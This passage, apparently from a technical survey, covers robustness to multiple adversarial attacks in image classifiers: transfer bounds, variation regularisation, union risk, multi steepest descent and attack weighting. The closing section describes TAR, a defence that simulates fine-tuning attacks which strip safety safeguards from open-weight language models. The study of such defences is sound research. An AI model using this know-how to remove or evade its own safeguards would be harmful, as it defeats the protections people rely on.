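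They treat a network as two parts. A feature extractor h turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier g turns the features into an answer. The variation of h over the target measures how far an attacker can move the features:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

T(x) contains every version of the picture x that the attacker may produce. For each picture, one finds the two allowed versions whose features lie furthest apart in ℓ2 distance, and then averages that distance over all pictures. The bound is

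L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ is the most that the classifier's output can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output. The proof is short. Take the worst change in T and the worst change in S. Their losses differ by at most ρσ times the distance between their features. Both changes belong to T, so this distance is at most the largest distance within T, which is what the variation averages.

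Enlarging the target adds candidates to the maximum, so the variation either grows or stays the same. If it grows, the guarantee weakens. The paper also proves a sharper version that replaces the variation with the largest feature distance between any change in T and the change in S closest to it. Under this version, a much larger target barely weakens the guarantee if all its additional changes produce features close to ones that the source can already produce.

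The linear classifier with weights 1 and 4 illustrates both bounds. Its total is the only feature, the source set contains ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, and the target set adds ℓ1 changes of up to 0.35. Target attacks can move the total by 1.4 in either direction, so the variation is 2.8. With the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), both constants equal 1, and the simple bound allows the loss to rise by up to 2.8. The sharper bound allows a rise of 0.4, because source attacks could already move the total by 1.0. The actual rise is 0.2, from about 0.6 at a margin of 0.2 to about 0.8 at a margin of −0.2.

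For the classifier with weights (2.5, 2.5), the ℓ1 attack moves the total by only 0.875, less than the 1.0 available to the source attack, so the sharper bound is zero and the robustness transfers completely. The attack sets are the same in both cases, so whether robustness transfers depends on what the model has learned as well as on the attacks.

### Variation regularisation

A designer who doesn't know the target cannot measure the variation over it. Dai and colleagues address this with an expansion function, which uses the variation over the source to set an upper limit on the variation over the target. For linear classifiers with two inputs and the two attack sets above, the target variation is at most 1.75 times the source variation. Reducing the source variation therefore lowers the limit on the target variation, even if the designer doesn't know about ℓ1 attacks.

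They prove that such a rule exists for linear feature extractors, under a mild condition on the weights, when the attacks limit distance under norms such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation in 315 saved copies of networks for each of two source attacks and found that all the points lay under a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging but describes only the networks they measured. The rule also needs a source attack to start from. If S contains only the original picture, every model has a source variation of zero, which gives no information about its variation under any target attack.

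Variation regularisation puts the idea into training. To the usual adversarial loss it adds a penalty, λ times the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the training picture:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

Projected gradient descent finds the pair by starting from two random points in the source set and pushing their features apart. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

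The table shows how this affected ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. Each column after the first two gives the accuracy when the attacker can use either the attack the network was trained against or the addition named in that column. Spatial attacks shift pixels by small amounts. The last column also includes stronger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes.

| Training | Unaltered images | Trained attack | Adding recolouring | Adding spatial attacks | Adding all of them |
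|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with regularisation | 72.9% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with regularisation | 85.2% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The rows without regularisation show both the best and the worst transfer. People would regard both recolouring and spatial changes as slight, but letting the attacker also recolour the picture caused almost no additional errors, while adding spatial attacks cut the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy from 47.5% to 4.4%.

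Regularisation raised accuracy against spatial attacks by up to 34 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy under the trained attack, but it lowered ordinary accuracy. With ℓ2 training, the network lost 3 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 11 points against all the attacks together, while with ℓ∞ training it lost 10 and gained only 10. A network that classifies 12% of pictures correctly under attack still fails by most standards, even if it started at 2%.

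Kaufmann and colleagues tested variation regularisation against other attacks by adding it to perceptual adversarial training, which uses a perceptual distance to limit how much training images are changed. This raised average accuracy on a subset of ImageNet from 26.2% to 29.5%, so the method also helped outside the original experiments, though only modestly.

The bound is more useful for designing training than for predicting losses. Dai and colleagues used it to forecast that their ℓ∞-trained network would have a loss of 9.9 under spatial attacks and 12.9 under ℓ∞ changes of twice the trained strength. The measured losses were 5.1 and 2.4. Both forecasts were too high, and their order was wrong, because the spatial attacks did more damage than the stronger ℓ∞ ones. In another case the measured loss was 1.51, above the supposed upper limit of 1.16. This is possible because the slope of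 the line was estimated from a sample of networks with an imperfect search, so the forecast was not a proven limit.

### The worst attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 existing defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. None of the defences had trained on all of them. As with the UAR, the benchmark divides each defence's accuracy against an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. It reports both the average of these ratios and the lowest one. The lowest matters because an attacker can choose the attack against which a defence is weakest.

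The highest average score was 67.76 out of 100, and the highest score any defence got on its own worst attack was 3.30. The position paper by Dai and colleagues later restated the second figure as 3.3% robustness, but it is the defence's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a specialist for that attack. If the specialist got half the pictures right, the defence got about 1.7% right. The defence's accuracy was at most 3.3%, because no specialist exceeds 100%, while random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 10%.

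The comparison is demanding because it measures one model against 180 specialized models, each of which had to handle only one attack. Perhaps no single model could score 100 against all the attacks, but that can hardly explain a score as low as 3.30.

Dai and colleagues found that spatial and elastic attacks were generally the hardest to resist. No defence averaged more than 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against spatial ones. Longer training of networks that used a perceptual distance raised their average score but lowered their worst-case score, because they became less resistant to elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but had little effect on the worst-case score.

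The evidence on network size is mixed. In the same experiments, smaller networks usually transferred better than larger ones, which Dai and colleagues attribute to larger networks overfitting to the attacks they train on. Kaufmann and colleagues found the reverse for networks without adversarial training. Average accuracy on the core attacks rose from 9.8% to 19.1% as one design grew from 29 million to 198 million parameters. Both findings could be right if size helps in general but also makes it easier to overfit to a particular attack.

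### Transfer between strengths of the same attack

Transfer should be easiest between weaker and stronger versions of one attack, because the weaker set lies inside the stronger one. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ strengths and tested each of them at all strengths. These are the accuracies:

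| Trained at | Tested at 0 | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 4 | Tested at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Robustness learned at one attack strength carries over well to weaker attacks and badly to stronger ones, so Hou and Liu's conclusion that it generalises poorly to other strengths is true only for stronger attacks. The network trained at strength 8 came within 7 points of the specialist at strength 1, came within 4 points at strength 2, and matched it at strength 4. The network trained at strength 1 fell 23 points short of the specialist at strength 8. The main drawback of training against strong attacks is the 11 points of accuracy lost on unaltered pictures.

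To avoid that problem, they built a single network that also takes the expected attack strength as input and uses it to rescale its internal features. The strength varied between training examples. On CIFAR-10, this network averaged 74.7% accuracy over the five strengths, against 71.2% for an ordinary network trained on the same kind of mixture of strengths. It also did better than the ordinary networks at strengths 5, 6 and 7, which it had not trained on.

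The results have three limits. The average of 74.7% assumes that someone sets the network to the attack's strength, which an attacker will not reveal. With the setting fixed at 8, the average was 73.1%, still higher than the ordinary network's, but with the setting at 0 and an attack of strength 8, accuracy was 11.7%. The unseen strengths all lay between strengths used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the protection transfers to stronger attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, the larger version of the network reached only 21.8% at strength 8, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

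This is progress on the easiest kind of transfer, between different amounts of the same change. It gives no reason to expect transfer from pixel changes to warping. Hou and Liu describe earlier methods' gains across diverse threats as limited, whether those methods used new training objectives, larger networks, several attacks or combinations of models.

### When to expect transfer

It is safest to assume that protection transfers when the training attacks include every attack in the new set. The model's accuracy under the new attacks is then at least as high as its measured robust accuracy against the training attacks, provided that the search used for the measurement was strong enough to find the attacks that succeed. A model trained specifically against the new attacks may still do somewhat better.

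If the sets of changes that two attacks allow overlap only partly, protection is likely to transfer when the additional changes move the model's features in much the same way as the trained ones. Recolouring seems to be such a case for ℓ∞-trained networks. Another case is an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on the 0–1 pixel scale, which allows far larger changes to a single pixel than the ℓ∞ training did. Adding this attack to the attacker's options left the loss of Dai and colleagues' network unchanged at 0.93.

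Training against one attack is unlikely to protect a model against attacks much stronger than the one used in training, or against attacks that alter a picture in a different way, such as by moving its contents around. Even a slight shift usually changes some pixels by more than the ℓ∞ limit allows, so a search through small pixel changes will not find it. Protection will probably also transfer less when a model has been trained very hard against one attack.

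These rules help little before an attack exists, because nobody can measure how it will move a model's features. Even for known attacks, the distance between two sets in pixels is a poor substitute for testing. If a test reveals an attack that gets through, adding it to training does not necessarily improve protection against other attacks. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together, they used twice the computation and raised the mean score on unseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

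## Training against several attacks at once, and how to weight them

When protection against one attack does not carry over to another, the obvious remedy is to train against both. Training can weight all the attacks equally or concentrate on whichever does the most damage. Concentrating on the worst attack makes sense if attackers can choose which attack to use, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

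### Average risk and union risk

Tramèr and Boneh define two ways to score a model against several attack sets S₁ to Sₙ. Let R(S) be the share of inputs the model gets wrong under the worst change in S. The average risk is the mean of the separate error rates:

average risk = [R(S₁) + … + R(Sₙ)] / n

The union risk is the error rate when the attacker may use a change from any of the sets and can choose a different set for each input:

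union risk = R(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

The union risk is never lower than the average risk, and the difference depends on how often the attacks fool the model on the same pictures. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of pictures. The average risk is 30%. The union risk is also 30% if both attacks succeed on the same pictures, but 60% if they never succeed on the same picture.

The average risk is the success rate of an attacker who picks an attack from the list at random, without checking which one works. The union risk is the success rate of an attacker who tries every attack on the list until one works. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union risk the more natural measure for security, and this seems right unless something prevents attackers from choosing their attack.

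### Three training rules

Average training runs every attack on each input and trains on all the altered versions. Maximum training runs the same attacks but trains only on the version with the highest loss.

On the linear classifier with weights (1, 4) and a margin of 1.2, an ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.60 and an ℓ1 attack of 0.35 gives a loss of 0.80. Average training minimizes the mean of the two losses, here 0.70, and maximum training minimizes the larger one, 0.80. For the classifier with weights (2.5, 2.5), the losses are 0.60 and 0.54, so the mean is 0.57 and the maximum is 0.60. The second classifier is therefore better under both rules, whereas the two classifiers tie under ℓ∞ training alone.

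Maximum training would minimise the union loss if each search found the worst change in its set. Real searches don't, and Maini and colleagues argue that running them separately wastes information, because each search ignores the changes that the other sets allow. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, runs one search over all the sets. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered input.
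2. For each attack type, take the step that suits it and move the result to the nearest point in that type's set. An ℓ∞ step moves every number equally, an ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and an ℓ1 step changes only the numbers with the largest gradients.
3. Compute the loss at each of these candidates and continue from the one where it is highest.

Multi steepest descent can begin its search with ℓ∞ steps and finish with ℓ1 steps if that raises the loss more. It may also need less compute than running a separate search for each attack. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, three separate searches use the equivalent of nine forward passes per step, while multi steepest descent uses six, for one gradient and three loss evaluations.

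### How the rules compare

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
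| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training on several attacks beat training on any one of them. Multi steepest descent raised union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack tested, from 40.6% to 47.0%. An ℓ∞ attack alone is enough to produce nearly all of its remaining errors, since its union accuracy is only one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy.

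Surprisingly, maximum training did worse than average training on union accuracy, which it is meant to improve. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the order was reversed, with maximum training at 42.1% and average training at 34.9%, while multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. Maini and colleagues attribute these reversals to the training process. On MNIST, maximum training passed 40% in only a tenth of the configurations they tried, while multi steepest descent passed 50% in about 40% of them.

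A later comparison found a much smaller advantage for multi steepest descent. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) used the same attack limits and network design on CIFAR-10. Multi steepest descent again reached 47.0%, but maximum training now reached 46.1% and average training 43.3%. The researchers averaged each network's weights over the last 40 of 100 passes through the data and kept the best version found during training. Differences in how well each method was tuned probably caused much of the original 12-point gap between maximum training and multi steepest descent.

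However, the two experiments are not fully comparable, because the tests that Xiao and colleagues describe all use gradients. Their ℓ1-trained network kept 89.8% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, while the corresponding network in the table kept 7.9% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. The newer union figures may therefore be too high.

### Attacks that no classifier can resist together

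Better training may not close the gap to models that specialize in one attack. Tramèr and Boneh call two types of attack mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average against both. They prove that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks are mutually exclusive for a simple artificial task.

The task has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₀, equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d numbers follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. Given the label, the numbers are independent of each other.

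With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that reads the label from x₀ is right 95% of the time. It can also add up the other 10,000 numbers. Their sum averages 300 for a positive input and −300 for a negative one, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

These two classifiers are vulnerable to different attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every number by 2η = 0.06 can shift the sum by 600, enough to make a typical positive input look negative, but hardly affects x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with an allowance of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 into −1 but can shift the sum by only 2. Someone who knows which attack to expect can choose the classifier that withstands it.

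Theorem 1 says that no classifier, however complicated, withstands both. The proof compares an ℓ∞ attack on inputs of one class with an ℓ1 attack on inputs of the other:

- The ℓ∞ attacker takes a positive input and lowers every number except x₀ by 2η. The altered input has the x₀ of a positive input, and its other numbers follow the distribution of a negative one.
- The ℓ1 attacker takes a negative input and reverses the sign of x₀. This also gives an x₀ distributed as in a positive input, with the other numbers distributed as in a negative one.

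The altered inputs have the same distribution but opposite correct labels. If a classifier answers "positive" to a share p of them, it is right on a share p of the altered positive inputs and 1 − p of the altered negative ones. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged. Let q be the share of "positive" answers there. Then

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½ [p + (1 − q)]

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½ [(1 − p) + q]

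and the two always add up to 1. The average error under these two attacks is therefore exactly ½, and the worst changes in the two sets can only increase it. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers "positive" achieves ½, so nothing can beat it. Union risk is at least ½ too, because it is never lower than average risk.

A similar result holds for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts can move x₀ to one of N positions, which hides it among the other numbers. The average error is then at least ½ minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

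The proof assumes that no feature in the task resists both attacks. Real photographs presumably contain some that do, such as an object's overall shape, so the theorem doesn't imply that robustness to several attacks is impossible in practice. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but they suspect that networks run into a similar conflict because the networks learn superficial statistics that behave like the features in the artificial task.

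### The measured cost

If resistance to one attack did not reduce resistance to another, a single network could at best match the specialist for each attack, so its union accuracy could be no higher than the weakest specialist's accuracy. The table compares this limit with what Tramèr and Boneh achieved. "Rotation" also includes small shifts, and the last column covers attackers who combine two types of attack.

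| Pictures and attacks | Weakest specialist | Average training, union | Maximum training, union | Maximum training, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 71.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 91.4% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | Not tested |

Maximum training fell 5 to 8 points short of the limit in the first three rows, consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's summary that robustness to several attacks usually adds 5 to 10 points of error. With both rules, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, even under attack. They could therefore fit the attacks they trained on, but what they learned did not fully carry over to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not find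 features robust to both attacks.

Accuracy on the union was also close to average accuracy. With ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, maximum training gave 61.1% accuracy on the union and 64.1% on average, so the network withstood either both attacks or neither for most images.

### Gradient masking

The last row of the table falls much further short, by 19 points, partly because of gradient masking. This happens when harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't indicate where they are. A gradient-based search then fails to find them, and the network looks more robust than it is.

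Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first layer of their MNIST networks. Most pixels in an MNIST image are background, with a value of exactly 0. ℓ∞ training with a limit of 0.3 produced filters that give no output until a pixel's value rises above 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise a background pixel enough to activate them, so the filters defend well against that attack. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels far above 0.3, but cannot use the gradient to find which ones to raise, because small changes to background pixels do not affect the filters' output.

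Gradient-based attacks can overstate a network's robustness, but attacks that only query the network's answers do not have this problem. Under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, an ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network trained on that attack. Under an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use gradients, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 14.0% and the ℓ2-trained network kept 81.7%.

A network trained on several attacks can lower its training loss by making its weaknesses harder for those attacks to find, without removing them. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks, trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, learned a threshold that had this effect. The network trained on the strongest attack for each example kept at least 70% accuracy under gradient-based attacks of each type. But its union accuracy, the share of examples it classified correctly under every attack, fell to 52.4% once the tests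 included gradient-free attacks. A weighting rule based on measured losses would give too little weight to an attack that failed only because the weakness was hidden, since the measured loss would be low.

Maini and colleagues found that multi steepest descent produced fewer threshold filters, which may explain its better results on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh propose training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several types of attack, and expect both to require a lot of computation.

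### Attackers who combine two types

The union contains every change from each set but no mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh therefore test what they call an affine attack, in which the attacker uses a fraction β of one allowance and 1 − β of the other. This attacker is more restricted than the one in the earlier example, who uses both allowances in full.

On a linear classifier, such a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes is no stronger than the stronger of the two alone. With weights (1, 4), the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 1.0 and the full ℓ1 attack by 1.4. Half of each lowers it by 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Every other split also lowers it by between 1.0 and 1.4, so a classifier that withstands each attack alone also withstands the mixture. The CIFAR-10 network came close to this pattern, losing only 3 points, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

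Rotations do not add up in this way. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Diminishing returns are a plausible explanation. If half the range of rotations causes most of the errors, the attacker loses little by using only that half and can use the rest of the attack budget for pixel changes.

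### Weighting attacks as a game

Average and maximum training are the two ends of a scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, describe the choices in between as a game. The designer picks the network's weights θ to make the loss small. An imaginary opponent picks a weight wᵢ for each of K attacks to make it large. The attack weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If Fᵢ is the loss under attack i, the objective for each input is

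min over θ, max over w of Σ wᵢFᵢ − (γ/2) · Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

The second term penalizes the opponent for moving away from equal weights, and γ sets the size of the penalty. When γ is zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst attack, as maximum training does. As γ grows, the weights approach 1/K, which gives average training. Small values of γ give conservative weighting, which puts most of the weight on the most damaging known attacks.

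For fixed losses the opponent's best choice has a simple form:

wᵢ = max(0, 1/K + Fᵢ/γ − μ)

where μ is whatever number makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose three attacks cause losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. With γ = 1, adding 1/3 to each loss gives 0.53, 0.83 and 1.43. Subtracting μ = 0.63 leaves −0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, and the negative number becomes zero. The opponent ignores the first attack and gives the other two weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

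With γ = 10, the losses count for a tenth as much, and the weights are roughly 0.29, 0.32 and 0.38. The table shows how the weights change with γ.

| γ | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weight on loss 0.5 | Weight on loss 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The threshold of 0.6 is the difference between the two highest losses. Whenever that difference is at least γ, the attack with the highest loss gets all the weight. A fixed γ therefore becomes less conservative as training reduces the losses. If all three losses halve, γ = 1 gives weights of about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.58 instead of 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

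The training algorithm changes the attack weights gradually. At each step, it raises each weight according to the loss of its attack, adjusts for the penalty, and projects the result back to weights that add up to 1. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step from equal weights gives about 0.29, 0.32 and 0.38, and further steps approach 0, 0.2 and 0.8 if the losses stay the same. The algorithm updates the attacks at the same time as the weights, and then updates the network. Wang and colleagues note that the general theory does not guarantee convergence for a game this complicated.

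### What conservative weighting guarantees

The opponent could have chosen any weights, so the value of the game limits the loss from all of them. Let V be the value the opponent achieves. If a real attacker uses attack i with probability pᵢ, then

Σ pᵢFᵢ ≤ V + (γ/2) · Σ (pᵢ − 1/K)²

With γ = 0, V is the highest loss, which is 1.1 in the example. No attack on the list, and no random mixture of them, can do more damage. An attacker who used the three attacks 20%, 30% and 50% of the time would cause an average loss of 0.74. Because the opponent can choose new weights for each picture, the limit also covers an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each one.

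A larger γ weakens the guarantee. For a single attack out of three, the extra term is γ/3. With γ = 1, V is 0.81 and the guaranteed limit is 1.14, close to the true maximum of 1.1. With γ = 10, V is 0.62 and the limit is 3.95, which is too loose to be useful. Designers who choose a large γ to stabilise training lose most of the guarantee, although the network may still do well in tests.

The inequality does not limit the loss from an attack outside the list, because neither a new type of attack nor a combination of two known types has an Fᵢ in the formula. In the MNIST experiment with rotations, accuracy under combined attacks was 21 points below union accuracy. Even for attacks on the list, the limit is only an estimate unless a certificate backs each Fᵢ.

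### What conservative weighting costs

Accuracy on unaltered pictures often falls. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, switching from average training to multi steepest descent raised union accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 3.5 points. If all errors are equally bad, the switch helps overall only when attackers alter more than 35% of the pictures. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, the threshold is 32%. Few systems face attacks on a third of their inputs, but errors that an attacker causes may be much worse than ordinary ones. If they are ten times as bad, the threshold in Maini and colleagues' experiments drops to about 5%.

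Maximum training can also be unstable. When two attacks cause losses of 1.00 and 1.01, a small update can change which is worse, and training then switches entirely to the other attack. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for the penalty term. But averaging is not always more stable. Xiao and colleagues saw accuracy fluctuate during training under every rule they compared, including averaging. Over five runs, the standard deviation of union accuracy was 0.4 points for maximum training and 1.9 for a method that picks one attack at random at each step.

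They trace some of the difficulty to the shape of the loss. In linear regression, ℓ∞ training produces kinks in the loss where a weight passes through zero, and ℓ1 training produces kinks where two weights have the same size. Training on both attacks produces both kinds of kink, however one combines the attacks. The slope changes abruptly at a kink, so gradient methods take less reliable steps near it.

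Conservative weighting can also waste training on attacks that never occur or that no training can stop. Suppose a designer adds a fourth attack to the example, so strong that the network can only guess among ten classes. Its loss is about 2.3, which is 1.2 above the next highest. With γ = 1, the fourth attack gets all the weight, and the network stops training against the other three. Leaving it out would improve protection against the others and lose nothing. The choice of attacks and strengths therefore matters more under conservative weighting than under averaging.

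There is little evidence that the weighting itself improves robustness. Wang and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Compared with averaging, the game raised union accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% in one network and from 84.3% to 84.8% in the other. When they added a term that encourages differences between the attacks, the advantage over averaging shrank to less than 0.2 points. These two attack sets overlap heavily, which limits the effect of changing the weights, so the benefit might be larger for attacks with less in common.

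Xiao and colleagues got good results with the opposite approach, giving an attack a larger training step when its loss is small. Their theory links a small loss to a smoother problem that allows faster learning. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, their method multiplies the usual steps by 3, 1.2 and 0.55. On CIFAR-10, its union accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 47.0% for multi steepest descent, but its average accuracy over the three attacks was higher, at 59.2% compared with 57.5%. It also did better on unaltered pictures. Concentrating on the worst attack raised union accuracy by less than one point in this comparison, though the caveat about gradient-based tests applies here too.

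Conservative weighting is still the natural default for a designer who expects attackers to choose their method, because it optimises accuracy against the most damaging attack. Average accuracy is a better target when attacks come in a known and stable mixture.

### Weighting examples instead of attacks

A designer can also weight the training pictures. Standard adversarial training counts every picture equally, although some are much easier to attack than others. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, multiply the loss on each attacked picture by

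e^(−α · margin)

The margin here is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer minus the highest probability it assigns to a wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1. With α = 2, a picture that the network classifies correctly with a margin of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.17. A picture it classifies correctly with a margin of only 0.1 gets 0.82, and one it misclassifies with a margin of −0.5 gets 2.72.

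Such weights depend on a good measure of vulnerability. An alternative called GAIRAT counts how many steps of projected gradient descent it takes to fool the network on each picture and gives more weight to pictures that need few. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, object that this number depends heavily on the path the search takes, and that GAIRAT is vulnerable to AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. Margins are also an imperfect guide, because Holtz and colleagues found that attacked pictures often end up in a class other than the one with the smallest margin. They instead train a small second network to set the weights, based on how it affects the main network's robustness on held-out pictures, and report gains of up to 5% in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

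Zeng and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knows the weights. This attacker picks vulnerable pictures more often, in proportion to the same exponential formula, and also uses the weighted loss to search for changes. Their baseline was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's answers to original and altered pictures. These are the CIFAR-10 results with α = 2:

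| Training | All pictures equally likely | Attacker picks vulnerable pictures | Attacker also uses the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.4% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| TRADES with reweighting | 54.1% | 23.6% | 19.8% |

Reweighting helped, but only by 2.7 points against the stronger attacker. On MNIST the gain was larger, from 51.5% to 65.6%.

The large drop from left to right comes mostly from changing how much each picture counts. For example, a network might get half its attacked pictures right with a margin of 0.5 and half wrong with a margin of −0.5, giving it an ordinary robust accuracy of 50%. With α = 2, each failure counts 2.72 and each success 0.37, so accuracy falls to 12% although the network's answers are unchanged. An attacker free to choose any pictures could submit only those the network gets wrong, which would bring accuracy to zero for any network that makes a single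 mistake.

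## Simulating attacks when training language models

Developers of language models can also train against a few simulated attacks and hope that the protection extends to others. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), designed for models with public weights, which anyone can download and fine-tune. A few steps of fine-tuning are enough to remove most safeguards from such models, so TAR simulates this fine-tuning during training.

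In the main experiments, the researchers tried to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, from answering questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests expert knowledge related to hazardous topics without asking for the hazardous details. Random guessing scores 25%. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, leaving out those close to the restricted one.

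In the threat model, the attacker has the weights and a limited amount of compute, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes attackers with a large share of the compute that went into the original model, since they could train their own. It also excludes jailbreaks.

### The inner and outer loops

TAR starts with a simple safeguard that trains the model to produce random internal activations when it reads hazardous text. This alone cut the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The two loops then make the safeguard harder to remove. Each round goes as follows:

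1. The inner loop picks a simulated attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, the algorithm measures on separate hazardous text how well the safeguard is holding in the copy.
3. The outer loop uses the gradients of these measurements to change the original weights, so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. The same update includes a loss on harmless text, which keeps the model's predictions accurate and its activations close to what they were.
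5. The algorithm discards the copy and starts the next round from the updated weights.

The knowledge experiments ran 750 rounds of 64 attacker steps each, or about 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how a change in the original weights alters each of those 64 steps, which takes too much computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the tampered weights and applies it to the original ones, treating the attacker's changes as fixed.

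The objective is

min over θ of λ · E [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + L_retain(θ)

where L_TR measures how far the safeguard has failed after the attack, L_retain is the loss on harmless text, and λ sets the balance between them. E is an average over the simulated attackers. TAR is therefore a form of average training.

The six simulated attackers for biosecurity each used one of three choices of text and one of two learning rates. Two fine-tuned on biology passages from a large text collection, two on a separate biology dataset, and two on harmless text followed by biology passages. All six used the same optimiser, changed all the model's weights and ran for 64 steps. This is a narrow sample of the ways to fine-tune a model.

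### The entropy loss and the length of the simulated attack

A fine-tuning attacker minimises cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. As a defence, Tamirisa and colleagues tried training a model to make the attacker's cross-entropy as high as possible. The model learned to raise it enormously in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered.

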